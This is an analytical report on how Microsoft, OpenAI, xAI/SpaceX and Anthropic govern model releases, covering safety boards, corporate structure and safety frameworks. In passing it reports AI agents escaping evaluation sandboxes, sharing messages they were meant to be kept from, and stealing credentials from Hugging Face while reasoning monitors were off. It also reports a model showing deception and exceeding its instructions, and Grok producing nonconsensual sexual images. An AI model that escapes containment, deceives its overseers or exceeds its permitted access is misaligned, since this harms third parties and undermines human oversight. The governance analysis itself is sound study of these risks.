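### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Before Microsoft built its own frontier models, it shared a safety body with OpenAI, the Deployment Safety Board. The two companies set up the board's review process in 2021, according to Microsoft's paper. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, both before a model's first release and before its use in later products. Staff from both companies documented the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product. In principle, this was a strong system because a second company checked each launch.

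In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, made this public in an interview with the New York Times (Roose, 2024). He said he had been told that the board learned of the test only through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

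Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. The NZ Herald's version of the article has only this denial. After publication, Shaw corrected himself, saying that Microsoft had found "after more research" that Bing did run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

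That admission is the best evidence for the story, because Microsoft had strong reasons not to make it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that the test lacked the joint committee's approval. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, has said that the required review was ignored.

A complaint on Microsoft's support forum also provides some evidence of the test from the time. On 23 November 2022, a user in India wrote that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. It is less clear that GPT-4 wrote those replies, since Microsoft says only some of the results came from GPT-4. No independent source supports Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing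 afterwards, though Microsoft's statement that the board later approved the test is consistent with it.

Semafor reported that Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested the Sydney chatbot in India. The 2023 policy paper uses Bing Chat as its example of a careful launch, with several rounds of expert testing before a limited preview, but that passage does not mention India.

The test was small and caused no known serious harm, and one could defend it as a cautious way to find problems before a wider release. But the board's opinion would have been most useful at that stage, because the model was new and the people it insulted had not agreed to test anything.

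The board failed because a launch could go ahead without it. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and a Microsoft product team could evidently connect an early model to Bing without any action by the board. If the model had needed the board's sign-off to run, Shaw could have looked up the approval date instead of having to correct a denial eighteen months later. The board also could not discipline a Bing manager, because Microsoft controlled that manager's promotions. Microsoft or OpenAI presumably controlled the board members' promotions too.

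OpenAI's management could also be casual about safety approval. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, Sam Altman told a colleague that the model didn't need safety approval and cited the company's general counsel, according to memos by Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist. The general counsel replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. OpenAI says the matter was not a big deal.

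The joint board would have had real power if OpenAI had withheld each new model's weights from Microsoft's product teams until the board approved a use, or if the two companies had written a contract with a penalty for launching without approval. Either change would have required OpenAI to confront Microsoft, which supplied its money and computers.

The joint board did help OpenAI's directors check what Altman told them. In the winter of 2022, he said that the board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, asked for the documents and found that only one had been approved. Unlike the joint board, OpenAI's directors could dismiss a chief executive, and they fired Altman in November 2023. The test in India was one of the warning signs that led them to do so, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record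 under the microscope*. Altman returned within five days, after Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to any employee who left with him.

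## xAI, from separate company to division of SpaceX

Over three years, Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, went from a benefit corporation to an ordinary company, bought the social network X and then became part of the rocket maker SpaceX. Musk was in charge throughout, so the case helps to separate the effect of corporate form from the effect of control. The comparison is rough, because Grok also became more capable over the same period and regulators paid it more attention.

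### Four forms under one owner

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk forms X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| May 2024 | xAI gives up its status as a benefit corporation |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI buys X |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| May 2026 | Musk says xAI will be dissolved as a separate company |
| Mid-2026 | SpaceX sells shares to the public |
| July 2026 | xAI takes the name SpaceXAI |
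| October 2026 | Musk says the name will change to SpaceXSI |

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record on Nevada's business portal, gives xAI's formation date. Less than two weeks after that date, Musk signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

xAI's stated purpose as a benefit corporation was to have a positive effect on society and the environment "taken as a whole", which doesn't mention AI or safety. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of how well xAI was meeting this purpose, and a published report. Delaware requires neither.

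xAI's public benefit corporation status lasted about 14 months. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarises a CNBC report, based on state records, that xAI dropped the status in May 2024. xAI didn't announce the change, and CNBC's report came out more than a year later. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for putting profit ahead of its founding mission. Dropping the status probably made little difference to how xAI treated safety, since the duty it imposed was vague and hard to enforce. But the repeal shows that a benefit corporation's purpose does little to constrain an owner with enough votes to remove it.

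Control did not change in either merger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, describes both as transactions "between entities under common control", an accounting term for companies that the same owner controls. Musk was xAI's chief executive and a director from March 2023 until SpaceX bought it, and he has run SpaceX since 2002. xAI had also begun offering Grok to users of the social network X in November 2023, before xAI and X merged.

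It is less clear whether xAI still exists as a legal company. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported the new name in July, but a month later *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) still called xAI a subsidiary. SpaceX's June filing also lists equipment leases held by xAI's subsidiaries. xAI's survival as a legal company matters about as little for safety as DeepMind Technologies Limited's does at Google.

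Musk announced the latest name, SpaceXSI, which has nothing to do with governance, after President Trump called for people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). He gave no date for the change (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI*, 2026).

### The risk framework

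xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework on 20 August 2025. By then xAI owned X and had no public-benefit duty.

The framework is unusual in setting numerical limits. For example, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 harmful requests of the kinds xAI restricts, such as requests for help with biological weapons. On MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe, it should lie in fewer than half of the cases.

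Numerical limits like these are easier to check than a promise to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, but they are loose. If a model answered 1 in 20 requests for help with a pathogen, and each rewording had an independent 5% chance of success, a novice would have about a 51% chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, and one answer may not be enough to make a weapon. Even so, a model could pass the test and still help a user who keeps rewording a request.

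The framework provides for "risk owners", employees responsible for areas such as weapons and loss of control. It doesn't name them or give them a veto over a launch. If the risk owner for biology wanted a six-week delay, nothing in the framework would stop Musk from launching on time.

xAI also had few people to apply it. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who worked on safety had left within a few weeks, and that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. These accounts rely on unnamed insiders, and a small central team can understate the work, since engineers elsewhere also train models to refuse requests. But a team of three can't test many models in depth, and it loses a third of its staff whenever someone resigns.

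### Safety reports before the SpaceX merger

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch and on the same day as the framework. When it released Grok 4.1 that November, the model card came out with it.

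xAI therefore reported more promptly during 2025, while its corporate form stayed the same. The criticism and the promises in xAI's draft framework are more likely causes than its corporate form. The faster reports didn't mean the models were safer. According to its model card, Grok 4.1 lied just under half the time on MASK, more often than Grok 4 and barely within xAI's limit.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

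In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them wearing bikinis or even less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly, including some pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

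xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January. Within a week it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes on X. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. The European Commission followed later in January. The new limits worked only partly. Reuters reporters tested Grok later that month and found that it still often made such images, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

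The harm didn't require a very capable model, and anyone at xAI could have found the problem before the feature went live by asking Grok to undress someone in a photograph. It isn't public whether someone did and was overruled. The episode was about which uses were acceptable, and the views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, on that question were well known. He had promoted Grok as less censored than its competitors and had objected to restrictions on its images.

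All of this happened before SpaceX completed its purchase on 2 February, so the purchase can't have caused it or the limits that xAI imposed in January. The earlier merger with X may have played some part, because Grok posted the images directly on a network that the same company owned. An unrelated owner of X might have cut Grok off on the first day. But Musk had controlled both companies before they merged, so even if X had stayed separate, he would have decided whether to do so.

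Regulators continued to scrutinize Grok after the purchase. SpaceX says the Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February into how Grok uses Europeans' personal data, including children's. Plaintiffs have also brought class actions over the images.

### What investors now learn about Grok

When a company sells shares to the public, it has to describe risks that it could mostly have kept to itself while private, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. In its filing, SpaceX warns about two of Grok's features by name, a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. It says they could cause harms including nonconsensual imagery, and that regulators could force it to restrict such modes. It also says Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores for violating store rules.

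These warnings are useful to outsiders, but they are weak evidence of caution. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves, because investors who have been warned will find it harder to claim that the company hid something. SpaceX had told investors about the danger that the two modes created, but it was still offering both in June, four months after it bought xAI.

*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, in part because of complaints about sexualised images. By August 2026 the figure was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Both sums also cover other disputes, such as those over privacy and patents, so neither shows the cost of the image complaints alone. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion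 in 2025, so sums of this size are unlikely to change its plans.

Outside investors have started asking questions, mostly about money. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group asked why SpaceX had not tested whether its AI business had lost value. Such questions could indirectly help safety if investors came to see Grok's scandals as a reason for a loss.

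### Money and computing power

The merger with SpaceX gave xAI a much richer parent. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. A lab in that position would struggle to hold back a product for six weeks. SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and rents computing power to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The contract is worth $15 billion a year at that rate, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025.

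SpaceX could therefore delay a Grok model more easily than Google could delay Gemini, though that doesn't mean it would. The same contract also gives idle chips a market price, so a safety team that asks for more computing power now competes with a paying customer as well as Grok's developers.

### A larger board that cannot dismiss Musk

Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the share sale. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that he would still hold about 82.4% after the company raised about $75 billion from the public at the planned price of $135 a share.

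SpaceX planned a board of eight. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, which rounds up to five. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has a majority of those votes too, so he can choose the entire board.

The directors are experienced investors and executives, but none of their biographies in the filing mentions work on AI safety. Luke Nosek sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it. Donald Harrison is a senior executive at Google, whose models compete with Grok. Antonio Gracias runs Valor, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI's subsidiaries under three contracts together worth about $20.2 billion, so he has an obvious interest in the AI business continuing to grow. These ties don't prove that any of the directors would judge a dangerous model badly.

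If testers found that a new Grok model could help a novice make a pathogen, these directors could vote to delay its release, but they could not dismiss Musk if he ignored the vote. Under SpaceX's charter, only the holders of Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Musk is therefore harder to remove than Zuckerberg, whom Meta's directors can at least formally dismiss.

The charter also lets Musk run businesses that compete with SpaceX. Even if the board blocked a model, he could start again at another of his companies. Similarly, DeepMind's proposed board would have had no power over Google Brain.

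Other shareholders have few ways to object:

- To sue the directors on the company's behalf, shareholders must together own 3% of its shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported for the combined company in February, that is $37.5 billion. In a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, $2 million can be enough to enforce the balancing duty.
- To put most proposals to a vote, shareholders need 3% of the voting shares for six months. They must also solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds less than 18%, so they would have to ask him for his support.
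- Disputes go to a Texas business court, with arbitration as a fallback. Shareholders cannot bring class actions or ask for a jury.

SpaceX acknowledges that someone may challenge some of these rules in court. For now, the listing has given outsiders more information about Grok than before but almost no power to act on it. That would change if Musk sold enough Class B shares to lose his majority of that class, since another holder could then gain control of the board.

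### Rocket launches and model launches

Musk's control explains xAI's record better than any of its legal forms does. The clearest improvements (the final framework, faster publication of model cards and the limits on images) all came between the two mergers, after outsiders complained. SpaceX has had little time to change anything, and in June it told investors that it had not finished many of the steps needed to integrate xAI, including new management and controls. It may yet adopt stricter release procedures, but Musk could waive them.

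Musk controls SpaceX, but he does not have the final say on every safety decision in its rocket business. The company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, to launch a rocket. After several test flights of its Starship rocket went wrong, the FAA required an investigation and would not allow the next flight until it had approved any fixes needed. Musk is chief executive of both the rocket and AI businesses, and the same board oversees them. But while an engineer who thinks a rocket is unsafe can point to a regulator whose permission Musk needs, a tester who finds two weeks before release that Grok will help users with a pathogen has to persuade Musk himself.

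## OpenAI and Anthropic as independent labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, and neither has an owner with a share of the votes close to Musk's. Both need enormous sums from investors, but each has tried to keep some decisions out of investors' control. A nonprofit foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and one of the foundation's committees can stop a release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses a majority of the directors. The foundation and the trust have real legal powers, but as far as outsiders can tell, managers still make most decisions about individual models.

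### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board kept full control of that company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board and no vote in choosing its members.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. In public, the four said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner later gave examples, including the safety approvals she had checked and the launch of ChatGPT, which she said the board learned about from Twitter.

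No shareholder could overrule the directors, yet they gave in within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, and Sutskever signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman came back as chief executive, though not at first as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

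The directors had formal authority (the legal right to decide) but lacked real authority (control over the outcome). Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the board had held out, it might have been left in charge of a nearly empty lab while the same researchers continued their work at Microsoft, where the board had no power.

The dismissal is imperfect evidence about safety because it was not a dispute about whether to release a model. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old board also handled it badly, giving the staff almost no explanation. Employees might have been slower to revolt if the directors had shown them a dangerous test result. Still, a future board that wants to stop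 a launch will have the same problem if most of the staff side with the chief executive and have somewhere else to work.

### What investors and the foundation got in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control. It argued in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* that investors putting in large sums wanted conventional shares. Soon afterward, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, planned to invest $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

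OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, turned the company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

| Holder | Approximate share of the company, October 2025 | Power to appoint directors |
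|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | All of them |
| Microsoft | 27% | None |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | None |

Later fundraising will have changed the percentages. The last column depends on Class N shares, a special class that only the foundation holds. Because of these shares, owning most of the profits doesn't bring control of the board, an arrangement that DeepMind's founders needed and never got.

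Investors got a great deal in return. The restructuring removed the cap on their profits, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the deal, points out in an update on how OpenAI has kept to its terms. The coalition counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. These matter most for safety:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
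- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings. Within a year, at least one more director must also serve on the foundation's board alone.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost.
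- The foundation must approve any change to the mission in writing. It must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to such a change, to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights.

The first condition is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. An OpenAI director who voted to launch a model that helps novices make pathogens could not defend the vote by arguing that holding the model back would have lost sales. But the condition covers only "safety and security" issues, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. If managers classify a chatbot's effect on lonely users as a matter of product quality, the directors can weigh that effect against profit.

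The notice requirement addresses a weakness of most of the other arrangements, which no outsider can enforce. Here, two public officials who own no shares have an interest in enforcement and 21 days to object before the foundation gives anything away. This protection depends on their willingness to use that power, and attorneys general have many other duties.

The foundation also has a conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which is money for medical research and other grants. If a long delay made OpenAI less valuable, the foundation would have less to give away. Its directors are supposed to put the mission first, but some could sincerely believe that the grants are part of the mission.

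### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's release procedure has three layers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards for dangerous models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework since 2023, management can approve or reject the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

Suppose OpenAI's testers find, two weeks before a launch, that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The model would probably reach the framework's "High" level, and OpenAI has committed not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If the advisory group asked for six more weeks, Altman could refuse. At Google, Pichai's decision would be final unless Alphabet's board stepped in. At OpenAI, the request could still go to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University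 computer scientist who doesn't work for Altman. The committee could order the delay, and Altman could not dismiss its members, although he has a vote on the foundation's board.

The committee existed before the restructuring. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, one of its first reasoning models. In a paper for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until it had resolved any safety concerns. The attorneys general therefore made an existing power harder to take away, because until then the board could have dissolved the committee by its own decision.

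Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best evidence that the committee uses its power. He said in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. No comparable account exists of Google's Launch Review forum or Meta's leadership team. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not identify the models. It isn't known how long the delays lasted or what they fixed, so they may have been short and procedural.

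The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive.

### What the committee could not see

The committee faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, one that did not involve a release. OpenAI was evaluating unreleased models' hacking skills in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

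Not For Private Gain pieces the events together from OpenAI's reports and the press:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other begin sharing messages |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the test, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI patches the server and resumes the tests |
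| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models did it |

The attack involved about 700 agents and more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. The agents stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI's usual monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on these tests.

The committee's power to halt releases did not help here, because the harm came from models that OpenAI had not released. On paper, its remit also covers development, so it could have ordered the tests to stop on 27 June, but only if it knew what the responders had found. It is not publicly known whether anyone told it. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation.

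The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The coalition campaigned against the restructuring and may be inclined to interpret a lack of public information as neglect, but its basic complaint is hard to answer. Directors who meet occasionally and have no investigators of their own learn about a crashed server only if a manager decides to mention it. They have the independence that Google's transferred testers lack, but perhaps even less access.

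The OpenAI foundation's directors are also not fully independent of the company. As of September 2026, all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, which they were supposed to oversee. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, each run a company that is an OpenAI customer. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board.

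OpenAI's written rules had also fallen behind. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the Hugging Face attack and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Yet the framework, last revised in April 2025, left the safeguards for a Critical model to a later update. OpenAI paused some training while it added protections, but its managers were working out the rules at the same time.

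In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first. For example, it leaves out the commitment to stop development at the Critical level. OpenAI says it will keep using both.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released the first Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), it did so because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing.

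OpenAI confirmed the report the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the new version had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

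The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 had drawbacks for OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Jackson doubts the theory that the decision was a publicity stunt to make the model look powerful, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

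Managers probably made the decision. Jain, a manager, announced and explained it. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part, and neither he nor Beaumont mentions the committee or either board. A decision by managers also fits the normal procedure, in which the advisory group recommends and management accepts, so the committee never has to use its veto. OpenAI also had good reason to credit the committee if it could, because its first annual report on the mission was nearly due and critics were asking for proof that the foundation's oversight worked.

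The committee may still have played a part. Kolter's account of earlier models shows that it can cause a delay just by asking for more data, and the public might never hear about that. Managers may also have acted first because they expected the committee to refuse, in which case its veto power influenced their decision without being used.

If managers did decide alone, the episode is good evidence about OpenAI's managers in September 2026 but weak evidence about the company's structure. Hassabis could have shelved a Gemini model while he ran Google DeepMind, if Pichai had let him. OpenAI's managers were also under unusual pressure to look careful. They had paused training of their most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

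The delay was short, roughly the six weeks that the head of safety asks for in the pathogen example. OpenAI kept the same underlying model, worked on its behaviour, and by mid-November had announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is still unclear what would happen if the fix took a year.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation. They thought this form let directors put the public first but gave them no particular reason to, since ordinary shareholders would still choose the directors. In 2023 the company announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a remedy.

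The trust holds Class T shares, a special class whose purpose is to elect directors. It has five seats for trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic must also notify them of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and later a majority. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

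The trustees can't block a model's release themselves. If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on launching the model that helps novices make pathogens, the trustees would need the directors they had elected to step in and overrule him, or they would have to replace those directors. That could take longer than two weeks. Anthropic's directors also have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' returns, whereas OpenAI's must ignore those returns when deciding safety matters.

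| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All | A majority |
| Direct power over a release | Yes, through its committee | None |
| Financial stake in the lab | Close to $200 billion | None |
| Who can weaken its powers | The foundation itself, after notice to two attorneys general | A large enough majority of stockholders |

The last row shows the trust's main weakness. Anthropic's announcement describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment, and the failsafe is a sensible precaution in case the five trustees prove foolish or fall out with each other. But investors could also use it to end the experiment because the trust was working as intended.

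The announcement didn't give the size of the supermajority. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who follows the labs' promises, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024) that without this number, outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust had any power.

The threshold matters because founders and employees own less of the company after each round of fundraising. If the threshold is 75% of the votes and founders and employees hold 30%, outside investors have 70% and need some insiders' votes to change the trust. If new share sales cut the insiders to 20%, the investors have 80% and can change it alone. The trust would lose much of its protection even though nobody voted to weaken it. Dozens of funds would still have to agree with each other, which a single parent company would not have to do.

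### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It sorts safeguards into levels and requires stricter ones as models become more dangerous. The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, until the safeguards caught up.

The second version of the policy, from October 2024, set out who makes decisions under it. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the post that month. The officer also receives staff reports of violations and must tell the board about serious ones. The chief executive and the officer together decide whether safeguards are good enough for a dangerous model, and they inform the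 board and the trust before going ahead. Only the board can change the policy, after consulting the trust.

This gives the trustees information, which OpenAI's committee seems to have lacked in the summer of 2026, but not much independence from management when a decision is made. Kaplan is a founder and an executive with a large shareholding, so he and Amodei have similar interests in a launch.

The procedure had its first serious case in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon. As a precaution, the company released the model with the stricter safeguards for that risk, though it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards were ready in time, so the case did not show whether Anthropic would accept a long delay.

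In April 2026 Anthropic went further and released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use the model's hacking skills to find and repair weaknesses in important software. According to the company's report on the model, its policy had not required this. Like OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic appears to have been more careful than its rules required, and it could also have decided otherwise.

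In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer includes the promise to pause development. The new version separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations. TIME reported that Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic could therefore continue developing a model it considers very dangerous if its leaders believe another lab is ahead. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and, in some cases, outside reviews of them.

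Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. If a careful lab pauses and the others don't, the world gets the same dangerous models a few months later and the careful lab has less influence over them. This argument may well be right, but any lab that isn't clearly in the lead can use it, and Google does when it counts competitors' models in its own risk assessments. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

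The change is the most informative test of Anthropic's structure so far. No parent company ordered it. The policy required the board to approve it after consulting the trust, which had already chosen several of the directors. The directors may have found Kaplan's reasoning convincing, but the structure was meant to keep competition from weakening Anthropic's promises, and it did not preserve the best-known one.

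### Whether investors and suppliers act like a parent

Critics of both labs say that independence means little for a company that can't fund itself. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies for money and computing power, much as a business unit depends on its parent, and some of those companies are also competitors.

At the time of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024 and supplies it with chips. Google, which owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, both sells it computing power and competes with it. Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX, which makes Musk one of its suppliers. To pay for this computing, a lab has to keep selling. It may be able to afford six weeks without a new model, but if customers leave for a competitor, it will have more trouble paying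 its suppliers and finding investors.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019, but not outright control. A few months earlier, it had cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic, having found no such influence. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Google has no seat on the board. The regulator was assessing competition, not safety, but its findings are useful independent evidence that two labs can depend on large suppliers to different degrees.

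OpenAI responds to the objection by saying that it can't carry out its mission without the money. Even a perfect board would have no frontier models to oversee if the lab couldn't afford to build them. Anthropic has long argued, similarly, that a careful company needs to be at the frontier to study the most capable models and influence how others behave. When it announced the trust, it added that commercial success and the public benefit usually align, so the trust is there for the cases in which they don't.

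These replies explain why the labs take the money, but they don't show that the labs could refuse an investor who wanted a dangerous model launched. A better answer is that investors have less direct control than a parent company. Pichai can order a launch at Google DeepMind the day he hears of a delay. Microsoft or Amazon would have to threaten OpenAI or Anthropic with a smaller investment, slower delivery of chips or something similar, and long contracts limit what they can threaten. The lab can also look for another supplier, and Anthropic already uses several. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that it will sometimes turn down a powerful customer.

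But in November 2023 OpenAI's employees pressured the board after Microsoft offered them jobs, so Microsoft did not need to threaten anyone. Employees with valuable shares may be a stronger source of pressure than any supplier, and neither OpenAI's foundation nor Anthropic's trust protects a board from that pressure.

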